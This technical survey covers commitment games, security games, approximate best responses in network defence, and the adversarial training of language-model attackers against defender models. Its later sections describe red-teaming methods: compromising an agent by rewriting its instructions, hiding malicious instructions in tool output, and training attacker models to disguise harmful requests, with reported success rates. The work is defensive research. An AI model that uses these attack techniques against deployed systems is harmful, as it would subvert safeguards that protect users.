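In a *Stackelberg game*, one player (the leader) commits first, and the other (the follower) responds after seeing the commitment. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that move in sequence. In a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, the follower plays a best response to every possible commitment and breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the leader picks the commitment that maximises its own payoff given those responses.

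A defender who commits first never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium. The defender can always commit to the mixed strategy from that equilibrium, and the attacker then chooses, among his best responses, the one best for the defender.

The standard way to find the best commitment is to solve one linear program for each attack. Let *u*ⱼₖ be the defender's payoff and *v*ⱼₖ the attacker's when configuration *j* meets attack *k*. For each *k*, the program looks for the mix that suits the defender best among those that make *k* a best response:

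maximise Σⱼ *q*ⱼ *u*ⱼₖ, subject to Σⱼ *q*ⱼ *v*ⱼₖ ≥ Σⱼ *q*ⱼ *v*ⱼₗ for every other attack *l*, Σⱼ *q*ⱼ = 1 and *q*ⱼ ≥ 0.

The defender then keeps the mix from the program with the highest result. In the two-by-two game, the program for *c* requires *q* ≤ 1/2 and has a maximum of 1, at *q* = 0. The program for *d* requires *q* ≥ 1/2 and has a maximum of 2.5, at *q* = 1/2. If no mix makes a particular attack a best response, the program for that attack has no solution and the defender can ignore it. Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, show how to merge all the programs into one.

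With 20 attack families and 50 configurations, finding the defender's best commitment takes 20 small linear programs, one per attack family. Searching a grid of mixes would be far slower, since even ten configurations in steps of one percentage point give about 4 × 10¹² mixes. In games that are not zero-sum, the best commitment is also easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to find in general.

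### When commitment changes nothing

By the minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference in a zero-sum game with mixed strategies, so the defender's optimal commitments are the same as its Nash strategies. The best attack for the attacker is also the worst for the defender, so the defender cannot steer the attacker towards a milder one. How the attacker breaks ties doesn't matter, because attacks that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

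The defender's own running costs don't change this, because they don't affect the attacker's choice, but the attacker's costs can. Adding the attacker's costs to the defender's payoff, as described earlier, preserves the Nash equilibria but changes which attack the defender would rather face, which matters when the defender commits first.

Suppose mounting A1 reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.1. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender plays D1, D2 and D3 with probabilities 4/19, 9/19 and 6/19. A1 then succeeds 40% of the time and the other two attack families 30%, so all three give the attacker a payoff of 0.3. The attacker plays each equally often, so the average success rate is 1/3. A defender who can commit first shifts the defence probabilities very slightly so that A2 becomes the attacker's best choice, which lowers the success rate to just over 30%. Some games used to train language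 models against each other are also not zero-sum, so the order of moves can matter there.

### Security games

Korzhyk and colleagues study *security games*, in which the two kinds of equilibrium often agree even though the payoffs are not zero-sum. The attacker picks one target, and the defender has limited resources to cover targets. Payoffs depend only on which target the attacker picks and whether it is covered, and covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Two deployed systems use such models with a defender who commits first: ARMOR, which has planned checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport since 2007, and IRIS, which assigns US air marshals to flights.

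A defender often doesn't know whether the attacker has watched the patrols. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this uncertainty doesn't matter if a resource that can cover some group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Every optimal commitment is then also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can use it in either case. The Nash equilibria are also interchangeable, which means that the two players' strategies still form an equilibrium if each player picks from a different one.

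The proof uses the fact that the defender's Nash strategies in a security game are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. Suppose an optimal commitment left the attacker more than this minimum. A mixed strategy that achieves the minimum must give more cover to every target that the attacker liked best under the original commitment. The defender can then remove just enough cover from those targets to make them the attacker's favourites again. The attacker still picks one of them, but each has more cover than it did originally, so the defender has gained and the original commitment was not optimal. Removing cover from single targets requires that a resource assigned to a group of targets can cover only part of the group.

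The following game shows what can happen when they can't.

| Payoff if covered / uncovered | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender** | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 |
| **Attacker** | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

A single patrol covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The defender would much prefer an attack on target 1. If the patrol covers the first pair with probability *x*, the attacker gets 5 − 3*x* from target 1 and 4 − *x* from target 2, so target 1 is a best response up to *x* = 1/2. Committing to *x* = 1/2 earns the defender 9.5. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker never attacks targets 3 and 4, so the patrol always covers the first pair. The attacker then picks target 2, and the defender gets −2.

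If the patrol could also cover single targets, the defender would commit to always covering target 2 and covering target 1 two-thirds of the time. This is a Nash strategy, as the theorem requires, but being observed still gives the defender a much higher payoff. An attacker who sees the mix is indifferent between the two targets, so covering target 1 slightly less draws him there and gives the defender almost 9.67. In every Nash equilibrium, he attacks target 2 and the defender gets −2.

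To see how often the two strategies differ, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With one attack at a time and patrols that had to cover two or three targets together, the optimal commitment failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games. This share fell to zero as the number of possible patrols grew.

Disagreement was much more common when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once. In one of their examples, the defender can cover one target and the attacker hits two. The defender loses 11 points if target 1 is attacked, or 10 if it is covered. Each of the other two targets loses the defender 3 points if attacked uncovered and nothing if covered. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender never covers target 1, because doing so reduces the loss there by only 1 point, and the expected loss is 12.5. The optimal commitment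 covers target 1 two-thirds of the time, which is enough to make the attacker hit the other two targets instead, and the expected loss falls to 5. An operator whose attackers can strike several services at once therefore can't assume that a Nash strategy is also a good commitment.

### What the attacker can see

The right calculation depends on what the attacker learns before choosing an attack.

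| Attacker sees | Defender should look for | Defender's payoff, two-by-two game | Attack success, three-by-three table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A Nash equilibrium | 1 | 1/3 |
| The mix, but not the draw | The best mix to commit to | almost 2.5 | 1/3 |
| Today's configuration | The best single configuration | 2 | 0.6 |

If attackers can identify today's configuration, the defender has no reason to randomise. In the two-by-two game, a defender who tosses a coin between *a* and *b* and lets the attacker see the result gets 1 or 2, so 1.5 on average, which is worse than always playing *b*. The operator should find the best attack on each configuration and deploy the configuration that does best against its own best attack. The one-sided list method of Nguyen and colleagues does this for sensors without listing every attack.

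The three cases also differ in what the players need to know. A defender who commits must know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker only has to see the defender's mixed strategy. An attacker who sees nothing must work out that strategy from the defender's payoffs, a requirement Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify in practice.

One proposed model for a defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching assumes that the attacker observes the mix with probability π. In the two-by-two game, moving from *a* to the equal mix always lowers the defender's payoff by 0.5, but adds 2 if the attacker is watching. The defender should therefore commit to the mix if π is above 1/4 and play *a* if it is below. In other games, the model's solution may match neither the Nash strategy nor the optimal commitment.

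Real attackers usually have to estimate the mix from what they have seen. With *q* = 0.51, an attacker who watches 100 independent draws has only about a 54% chance of seeing *b* in more than half of them. If he plays *c* the rest of the time, the defender averages about 1.6 instead of 2.49. Raising *q* to 0.6 increases that chance to 97% and the defender's average to about 2.35. The defender needs a wider margin when the attacker can observe less.

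### A closed-form model

*Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) derives formulas for the defender's best commitment. The defender divides protection among several assets, and the attacker sees the protection probabilities before picking a target. The derivation requires every asset to be equally worth attacking, so one protection probability determines all the others. The defender then chooses that probability to maximise his payoff.

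This last choice depends on how often the attacker picks each asset. The defender doesn't know these frequencies when he commits, and an indifferent attacker could choose any. In the paper's example with eight assets, the formulas leave two candidates, protecting only asset 8 or spreading protection over the other seven. If the defender spreads it, his payoff can range from −2.8, if the attacker picks asset 7, to 3.3, if the attacker picks asset 5.

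Solving one linear program per attack removes the ambiguity. The defender should start from the spread and move a little protection from asset 5 to the other six. Attacking asset 5 then becomes the attacker's only best response, and the defender gets almost 3.33, the most any commitment can achieve here. The example is also not a security game, because protecting asset 8 raises the attacker's payoff there from 4 to 5.

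### MaMa: committing to a visible design

A designer may have to commit to something much more complicated than a list of probabilities. In *MaMa*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026) study systems in which several language-model agents share a task and use tools such as email or code execution. A design specifies the agents, their instructions and tools, and which agents can communicate. The attacker sees the design, takes over one agent and rewrites its instructions.

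The designer maximises the sum of two quantities, the quality of the system's work when it isn't attacked and its safety under the worst attack. The attacker only minimises safety. Quality without an attack depends on the design alone, so including it in the attacker's objective wouldn't change the attacker's choices, and the game is in effect zero-sum. The order of moves still matters because the designer deploys a single design rather than randomising over several.

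The method works as follows:

1. A language model, the Meta-Agent, picks an earlier design from an archive, usually a high-scoring one, and revises it in light of the strongest attacks found on it.
2. The program runs the new design without an attack and scores the quality of its work.
3. A second language model, the Meta-Adversary, tries 25 attacks on the new design, learning from the most successful ones as it goes.
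4. The archive stores the design with its scores and its five strongest attacks, and the process repeats.

At the end, the designer selects the design with the highest combined score. Unlike the alternating loop, MaMa evaluates each design by the attacks found against that design and keeps the best one so far, so a cycle among recent designs can't undo earlier progress.

Nöther and colleagues tested this in six environments. GPT-5.1 designed the systems, Qwen3 32B attacked them, and Llama 3.3 70B ran the agents. A judge model rated safety from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. The table gives averages for four environments. The scores under attack cover the five strongest attacks found. The initial systems already had common safeguards, such as limits on which tools each agent could use.

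| Environment | Initial system, no attack | Initial system, attacked | MaMa design, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

Quality stayed about the same or improved. Many of the designs required one agent to request an action, a second to draft it and a third to approve it, so a single compromised agent could do less damage.

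The designs also resisted some attacks they had not been built for. In travel planning, attempts to make a particular agent carry out a particular harmful action succeeded 17% of the time, down from 56% with the initial safeguards. Malicious instructions hidden in tool output succeeded less than 1% of the time in the same setting, compared with 10% for the best alternative defence. In code generation, however, MaMa did no better than existing defences against such instructions. Most designs stayed fairly safe with up to three compromised agents, but safety often dropped steeply beyond that. Preparing the personal assistant for three compromised agents from the start cut its quality from 3.4 to 1.5 and raised safety only from 4.0 to 4.2.

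The theory assumes that the attacker finds an exact best response. Here a language model made 25 attempts, with no known bound on how far they fall short of the best response, so the safety scores are optimistic estimates of the worst case. The scores also average the five strongest attacks, which makes a design look safer than the single strongest attack would. Scores were similar when a different model, Gemma 3 27B, ran the attacks, which is some evidence that the designs had not merely adapted to the kinds of attack Qwen3 produces. But an adversary could use a much larger model than either of these.

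## Approximate best responses in network defence

A company network can contain thousands of machines, and an attack on it unfolds over many steps. Nobody can compute exact best responses in a game of that size, so researchers approximate them with heuristic searches or reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The double oracle method still runs with approximate best responses, but it may stop at a result that is not an equilibrium.

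### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the usual framework, called *policy-space response oracles* or PSRO. Each option on a menu is now a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action from what the player has observed so far. A defender's policy might decide after each alert whether to isolate a machine, and which one. Neural networks usually represent the policies. The method works as follows:

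1. Each side starts with one policy that acts at random.
2. The program simulates every pair of policies and records the average results in a payoff table.
3. A *meta-solver* uses the table to compute a mix over each side's policies.
4. A reinforcement-learning run trains a new policy for each side. The program draws the opponent for each practice game from the other side's mix.
5. The program adds the new policies to the menus, simulates the missing pairs and returns to step 3.

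The opponent's mix stays fixed during step 4, so training is an ordinary single-player learning problem. The table grows quickly, because when each side has *K* policies, adding one to each creates 2*K* + 1 new pairs. With 20 policies per side and 200 simulated games per pair, the new pairs require 8,200 games.

The meta-solver determines which procedure PSRO reproduces. If it puts all the weight on the opponent's latest policy, PSRO becomes the alternating loop, except that both sides respond at once. Equal weights on all past policies give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues prefer to give every policy at least a small probability. A policy trained only against equilibrium opponents may never encounter the situations that other opponents create, so it may handle them badly.

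### What a stopped run guarantees

Suppose each oracle always returns a response within ε of the best one. The run stops with mixes *p* for the attacker and *q* for the defender, because neither new response improves on the restricted value *v*. Then:

- The attacker's new response scores at most *v* against *q*, so the best attack in the full game scores at most *v* + ε.
- The defender's new response holds *p* to no less than *v*, so the best defence in the full game holds it to no less than *v* − ε.

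The equilibrium gap is therefore at most 2ε. Since *p* against *q* gives exactly *v*, neither side can gain more than ε by switching.

Simulation adds a second error. If every simulated success rate is within η of the true rate, the two limits become *v* + ε + η and *v* − ε − η. The true result of *p* against *q* may also differ from *v* by η, so a player might gain up to ε + 2η by switching. With *v* = 0.33, ε = 0.03 and η = 0.02, the best attack succeeds at most 38% of the time. The meta-solver can add a third error because, as Wang and colleagues note, programs rarely solve the restricted game exactly.

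In a reinforcement-learning run, ε is usually unknown. If training misses A4, which succeeds 43% of the time against the equal mix of D1, D2 and D3, the run stops with a measured gap of zero, as it would if A4 did not exist.

Repeating the training with different random seeds helps to some extent. If each run had a 30% chance of finding an existing improvement, ten independent runs would all miss it about 3% of the time. But the operator doesn't know that chance, and it may be zero if the network cannot represent the missing attack. A successful search is easier to interpret. If fresh simulations confirm that a new attack succeeds 43% of the time, the worst-case attack success rate against the defence is at least 43%, however poor the oracle is.

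### When another iteration makes the defence worse

Users of PSRO usually stop it early in large games, so the quality of the intermediate mixes matters. As with D4 earlier, a new policy can receive all the weight in a mix even if a policy not yet on the list defeats it.

The following zero-sum game shows how large the effect can be. The entries are the row player's payoffs.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
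| **1** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | −*K* |
| **3** | 0 | *K* | 0 |

If both menus contain only option 1, each player could gain 1 by switching to option 2, so the gap is 2. Once both menus also contain option 2, both players always use it. Each could then gain *K* by switching to option 3, so the gap is 2*K*. With *K* = 2, the gap rises from 2 to 4, as in the earlier example of McAleer and colleagues. *K* can be any number, and *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) also notes that the increase before convergence can be arbitrarily large. The gap falls to zero once option 3 is on both menus, but stopping one iteration earlier gives the worst mix of the whole run.

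The anytime method of McAleer and colleagues avoids this by choosing each player's mixed strategy against an unrestricted opponent. Here each player would use option 1 with probability *K*/(*K* + 1) and option 2 otherwise, which keeps the gap below 2.

To approximate this mix in a large game, the defender can update the weights on its menu with a no-regret method while the attacker's oracle responds to each update. Let *v*′ be the lowest worst-case success rate of any mix of defences on the menu, and let *R* be the defender's average regret. An attacker who plays a best response in every round has no regret, so by the earlier argument for no-regret methods, the worst case of the defender's average mix is at most *v*′ + *R*, or *v*′ + *R* + ε if the oracle is only within ε of the best response. Adding a defence to the menu never raises *v*′, so the worst case can rise by at most *R* + ε.

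A separate reinforcement-learning run after every update would take far too long, so *Anytime PSRO* keeps training a single opponent while the mix changes. This version has no such guarantee, but its mixes were much less exploitable than those of ordinary PSRO in tests on a small poker game and random games.

### MetaDOAR and the filtered network

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) applies double oracle to simulated networks of up to 10,000 devices. It builds on DOAR, an existing solver that trains two neural networks for each response. One proposes actions, and the other, the *critic*, estimates their long-run payoff. Evaluating actions on every device takes too long in a large network, so the new version, MetaDOAR, lets each side act on only a few devices at a time. In the main experiments, a learned filter picks three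 devices out of 1,000, or four out of 10,000.

The filter scores each device by its number of connections, whether the player can see it, whether the attacker controls it, and the current state of the network. During training, a device's score tends to rise if the player does well while the device is selected. A device can therefore score highly because something else went well at the time. Lanier and Vorobeychik describe the rule as a heuristic.

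They also prove a limit on how much the filter can cost. Against a fixed opponent, let Δ be the largest long-run loss from having to choose a permitted action at a single step. If each step's payoff counts γ times as much as the previous step's, the total loss is at most

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ).

The experiments use a γ of 0.99, so a filtered response is within 100Δ of the best one. The proof assumes the player always picks the best permitted action, but the program relies on a learned critic and on stored estimates that may be out of date. Lanier and Vorobeychik don't estimate Δ, so the theorem doesn't provide a value for ε.

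They compared MetaDOAR with DOAR and five other learning methods. The table gives the average player payoff per device at the computed equilibrium.

| Devices | MetaDOAR | DOAR | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.5 | 24.9 | 50.0 |
| 50 | 2.97 | 0.008 | 2.27 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

MetaDOAR has the highest score at every network size, but the error estimates come from only two random seeds. With ten devices, the estimated errors for the leading methods are between 20 and 25 points, so MetaDOAR's narrow lead there is little evidence that it performs better.

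It is also unclear what the score measures. Lanier and Vorobeychik's convergence plot averages the attacker's and defender's payoffs, and the table seems to do the same. They define the game as zero-sum, so this average should always be zero. If the programmed payoffs are not exact opposites, a higher score could just as easily come from a more successful attacker as from a better defender.

The MetaDOAR experiments did not measure an equilibrium gap. In the 1,000-device test, the average payoff levelled off after about three iterations, but this could happen without convergence if training stopped finding improvements. The attackers came from the same double oracle runs, so MetaDOAR's defenders faced attackers with the same kind of filter. In one test, allowing 15 or 150 devices through the filter instead of three hardly changed the score. The filter may therefore lower the score very little,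 or the training may have been unable to use the extra devices.

### RADAR and its restricted game

In Lin and colleagues' sensor game, finding an exact best response to a mixed strategy is NP-hard for both sides, so both oracles are heuristics. Some of the networks are small enough to list every option, which lets them measure the error more directly.

The defender's oracle, RADAR, begins with the strongest sensor on every corridor, which usually exceeds the budget or another limit. It then weakens or removes sensors one at a time, preferring changes that most reduce the excess over the limits per unit of payoff lost. Once the plan meets every limit, RADAR tries upgrading single sensors, making further cuts if needed, and swapping the equipment of two corridors. It stops when none of these changes helps.

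The attacker needs the route with the highest average chance of escaping detection over the defender's mix. One generator proposes the best route against each configuration in the mix, but this can miss the best route overall. Suppose the defender uses two configurations equally often, and three routes escape with these probabilities:

| Route | First configuration | Second configuration | Average |
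|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Route Z is the best choice, but the first generator produces only X and Y. A second generator averages the logarithms of the escape probabilities, so a shortest-path algorithm can be used again. It finds Z here, but it would also rank a route with an escape probability of 0.4 against both configurations above X, even though X has a higher average escape probability. The program therefore collects several candidates from both generators and compares their actual average escape probabilities.

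In tests on small networks, the first generator found an exact best response in 54% of cases. The second found one in 98.6% of cases when it proposed eight routes per target, and the two together found one in 99.2%.

The full method, RGR, uses these oracles to expand a restricted game. Lin and colleagues compared RGR's Nash solutions with those of the complete game on networks with four to eight junctions. Over 500 runs, the defender's payoff differed by an average of 0.47% of the possible range. The difference reached 15.7% in the worst run, although neither oracle had found any improvement and the attacker's response was exact. RADAR may have missed a better sensor plan in that run. The payoffs are not generally zero-sum, so the complete game may also have several equilibria with different payoffs, and the solver may have picked a different one.

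RADAR could plausibly have missed a plan, because it made large errors in some other tests. In 3,500 cases where the attacker could see the defender's configuration, RADAR found the best configuration 47% of the time. It fell short by 3.6% of the payoff range on average, but its largest shortfall was 48%. A simpler method that starts without sensors and adds them one by one fell short by 43% on average.

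For networks with nine or ten junctions, Lin and colleagues had no complete solution to compare with. They report only the gains that their own searches could still find, and they state that finding no gain doesn't prove an equilibrium. On irregular networks with ten junctions, the Nash version finished 87 of 100 runs, and the average remaining gain was much larger than on the nine-junction ones. Attackers who used routes outside the generated set might do even better.

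### Restricting what defenders see

The third system, from *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, is a game of capture the flag on a street map. Every defender follows the same fixed rule, such as chasing the nearest attacker. The defence can change its behaviour only by hiding parts of the map from individual defenders before the game. For example, a defender who can't see one attacker may go after another. The attacking team picks one of three movement rules.

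The attacker has only three rules, so its oracle compares them all and finds the exact best response, apart from simulation error. The defender's oracle is a neural network that removes locations from each defender's map one at a time. Its main reward is the negative of the number of flags captured. The program stops when the value of the restricted game barely changes and the attacker has no new rule to add.

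The table shows the average number of captures over ten random starting positions per row. The most the attackers could achieve was two.

| Defenders' rule | Locations on the map | Everything visible | Random restrictions | Learned restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase the nearest attacker | 100 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Patrol near the flags | 100 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Patrol near the flags | 200 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.65 |

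Random restrictions gave no clear benefit, so the improvement comes from choosing what to hide. In some trials the method found nothing better than full visibility. In some of these no improvement was possible, but in others it was unclear whether the oracle had missed a better restriction.

This uncertainty disappears when the defence reaches zero captures. No defence can do better than zero, so the result is an equilibrium of this game even if the defender's oracle is poor, provided the simulated results are accurate. In one case on the larger map, the method reduced captures from two to zero. More generally, reaching a known limit on the payoff can confirm a solution when the oracle cannot.

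The equilibrium covers only three attackers, and the experiments included no others. Whenever a new attack rule entered the restricted game, it received the highest weight, which suggests that the restrictions had been tailored to the earlier rules.

### Threshold strategies in intrusion response

These three systems restrict the search because a complete one would take too long. In *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) and *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), Hammar and Stadler instead restrict it to strategies of a form that provably includes a best response. Their defender watches security alerts and has a limited number of defensive actions, each of which can disrupt normal service. The attacker decides when to start an intrusion and when to abandon it. Both therefore face an *optimal stopping* problem, in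 which the main decision is when to act.

The defender can't see whether an intrusion is under way, but can use the alerts to calculate its probability, *b*. Hammar and Stadler prove that, under certain conditions, one of the defender's best responses is to act whenever *b* reaches a threshold.

The reason is easiest to see when there is one defensive action and the attacker's behaviour doesn't depend on *b*. Let *W*(*b*) be the defender's expected payoff from acting now and *V*(*b*) the highest expected payoff the defender can achieve.

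- *W* is a straight line, because it averages the payoffs with and without an intrusion.
- *V* is convex, because extra information about which of two probabilities is correct can't make the defender worse off.

Suppose acting is best at both *b*₁ and *b*₂, so that *V* = *W* at these points. Since *V* is convex, it can't rise above the straight line *W* between them. It can't fall below *W* either, because acting is always allowed, so acting is best everywhere between them. If acting is also best when an intrusion is certain, then it is best at every probability from some threshold up to 1.

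When the defender has several actions, Hammar and Stadler also assume that higher alert counts become relatively more likely during an intrusion. The defender's best response then has one threshold for each number of actions remaining, and the threshold rises as the defender uses them up. The attacker also has a best response with thresholds, provided the defender becomes more likely to act as *b* rises.

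Considering only threshold rules makes the search much smaller. If we round *b* to 100 levels, a defender with one action has 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, or about 10³⁰, but only 101 of them are threshold rules. Hammar and Stadler then run *fictitious self-play*, in which each side repeatedly learns thresholds that do well against the opponent's average strategy. The learned thresholds are still approximate, but the program has to tune only a few numbers.

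If each side always has a best response of threshold form, an equilibrium between threshold strategies is still an equilibrium when all strategies are allowed. Any profitable deviation would imply a threshold strategy that is at least as profitable, which contradicts the equilibrium. MetaDOAR's filter has no such guarantee. If it removes the device on which the best action is possible, further training on the remaining devices can't show that a better action was available.

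The proof depends on its assumptions. If an attacker can suppress alerts, a quiet period might be a sign of intrusion, and the threshold rule could then fail. The model also simplifies the contest to a question of timing, for convenience.

Restricting only the defender is safer when an operator has to restrict the search without a proof. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's computed success rate can then be too high but not too low, apart from errors in the oracles and simulations, as the earlier comparison of menus showed. MetaDOAR, RGR and the capture-the-flag method also restrict the attacker, so an attacker without those limits could do better than their results suggest.

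## Training language-model attackers and defenders against each other

In the network games above, each side chooses among actions such as isolating a machine. When the defender is a chatbot, the options are texts: every prompt an attacker could write and every answer the chatbot could give. Nobody can list these, so developers train one language model to attack and another to defend. One pass through the loop works as follows:

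1. A program draws a *seed*, a plain request that is either harmful or harmless.
2. The attacker model rewrites the seed as a prompt meant to mislead the defender.
3. The defender model sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it.
4. A third model, the judge, scores the answer, for example by labelling it as safe or unsafe and as a refusal or not.
5. A reinforcement-learning step adjusts the models' weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, so that texts with good scores become more likely.

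Each step changes the weights only slightly, so neither side plays a full best response. This may not be a drawback, since the linear classifiers of Balcan and colleagues did worse as the defender came closer to an exact best response.

The updates can take three forms. *Alternating* updates freeze one model while the other learns, then switch their roles. *Simultaneous* updates change both models after every batch of conversations. *Population-based* updates keep old models and train new ones against a mix of them.

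The population-based form came first, in 2023, when Ma, Yang and colleagues built a red-teaming solver that applies the principle of policy-space response oracles to language models. The solver keeps a growing table of attacking "red-team" and defending "blue-team" models. It retains old attackers in case newer defenders lose the ability to handle them, but with 20 models per side, it has to store 40 models and test 400 pairs.

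More recent methods keep only the current attacker and defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) trains two separate models with a method called AdvGame. *MAGIC* (February 2026) also uses two models but updates them in turn. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, May 2026), a follow-up to Self-RedTeam by a different team, introduces Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which gives each role its own small set of weights.

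| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Updates** | Both roles together | Simultaneous | Alternating, 15 steps per turn | Both roles, with separate gradients |
| **Weights** | One shared set | Two models | Two models | Frozen shared model, one add-on per role |
| **Attacker's reward** | Opposite of the defender's | Swapped goals | Opposite of the defender's, plus a format bonus | Opposite of the defender's |
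| **Judge in training** | WildGuard, a safety classifier | General language model that compares two texts | Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier | WildGuard |

The experiments use open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are small by current standards.

### One model in both roles

Sharing weights saves memory, but every update for one role also changes the other. Let *r* be the defender's reward when the attacker writes prompt *a* and the defender gives answer *d*, and let π be the probability that the model assigns to a text. La Malfa and colleagues write the combined update as the average of

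*r* × (∇ log π(*d* | *a*) − ∇ log π(*a*)),

where each ∇ log π is the change in weights that makes a text more likely. If the defender resists an attack, *r* is positive, so the answer becomes more likely and the attack less likely. The model learns to avoid writing prompts that it already handles well, which needn't lead it to stronger ones. If the attack succeeds, the same weights have to make the attack more likely and the unsafe answer less likely. The formula credits each role only for its own text. If each role's gradient also covered the other's text, the two would cancel exactly, because the rewards are opposites.

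La Malfa and colleagues argue that these conflicting updates weaken the attacker. Whether they do in practice depends on how often the two gradients point in opposing directions, which the formula alone doesn't determine. Paulus and colleagues also worry that a single model may settle on refusing to write attacks at all.

ABS freezes the original model and trains a low-rank *adapter* for each role, which is an addition to some of the model's weights. The adapters increase the number of parameters by 1% to 3%. In a test with 100 harmful requests, ABS attackers succeeded against the original Qwen model 35% of the time with 3 billion parameters and 24% with 7 billion. Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 18% and 9% of the time. When each method's attackers faced the other's defenders, ABS attackers succeeded 17% and 18% of the time, and Self-RedTeam's succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes. The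 second test's results depend on both the attacker's strength and the opposing defender's weakness, so the first test is better evidence that separate weights produce stronger attackers.

Stronger attackers did not reliably produce safer defenders. On disguised harmful requests from the WildGuardTest benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter ABS defender failed 12.2% of the time, compared with 23.4% for Self-RedTeam. At 7 billion parameters the rates were almost equal, at 16.9% for ABS and 17.8% for Self-RedTeam, and at 14 billion Self-RedTeam was slightly better, at 11.6% against 13.1%. ABS's clearest advantage in usefulness was also at the smallest size, where average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1% with Self-RedTeam but only to 73.8% with ABS.

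### Whether the attacker should want the opposite

Self-RedTeam treats the game as zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues object that this makes the attacker's task too easy. A defender should give a safe, relevant reply to a harmful request and a helpful answer to a harmless one. If an attacker makes the defender produce gibberish, the defender has done neither, so in a zero-sum game the attacker wins without getting help with anything harmful.

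AdvGame therefore trains the attacker to make the defender comply when the seed is harmful and deflect the request when the seed is harmless. Gibberish achieves neither goal, and a rewrite that drops the seed's meaning always loses to one that keeps it.

For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender gives two answers to each. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt, then compares the two winning answers to decide which prompt served the attacker better. The updates make the winning texts more likely than the losing ones, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Paulus and colleagues prefer comparisons to numerical scores because language models compare texts more reliably than they score them.

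MAGIC's rewards allow a check on how much gibberish would pay in a game that is nearly zero-sum. The defender gets 1 for an answer that the judge considers safe and −1 otherwise, plus or minus 0.5 for refusing or answering as it should:

| Seed | Answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | 0.5 |
| Harmful | Unsafe | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Safe and not a refusal | 1.5 |
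| Harmless | Refusal | 0.5 |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus 0.5 if it uses the required format or minus 0.5 if it doesn't. The format term depends only on the attacker's own text, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum one. If the seed is harmful and the judge labels a gibberish response as safe and not a refusal, the attacker gains 1 for provoking it, compared with 3 for an unsafe answer. The attacker therefore has the incentive that Paulus and colleagues describe, but it has a stronger incentive to elicit unsafe answers.

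They also predict that a defender trained in a zero-sum game won't be robust, which is too strong. MAGIC's defender cut attack success on WildGuardTest from 36.5% to 2.3%. The ablations in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, don't include a zero-sum version of AdvGame. The AdvGame variant closest to Self-RedTeam did better than Self-RedTeam, but the two differ in both rewards and weight sharing.

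Leaving the zero-sum case has a theoretical cost, because the earlier guarantees for average strategies no longer apply. The penalty for moving away from the original model gives AdvGame a different guarantee, a unique equilibrium. For a given prompt, the defender's best response is to give each answer *y* a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β),

where π₀ is the original model, *R* the reward and β = 0.1 the strength of the penalty. If an unsafe answer scores 1 below a safe one, its odds fall by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, but never to zero. This equilibrium also assumes a defender that knows whether the seed was harmful. The real defender has to infer this from the prompt.

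### The theorem that equilibrium is safe on every prompt

Liu and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for Self-RedTeam, which is that the defender's average reward at a Nash equilibrium is at least zero on every prompt. The defender can always refuse and get a reward of at least zero, so the value of the game is at least zero. If some prompt gave the defender a negative average reward, the attacker would switch to it and push the defender's average reward below the value of the game, which can't happen at a Nash equilibrium.

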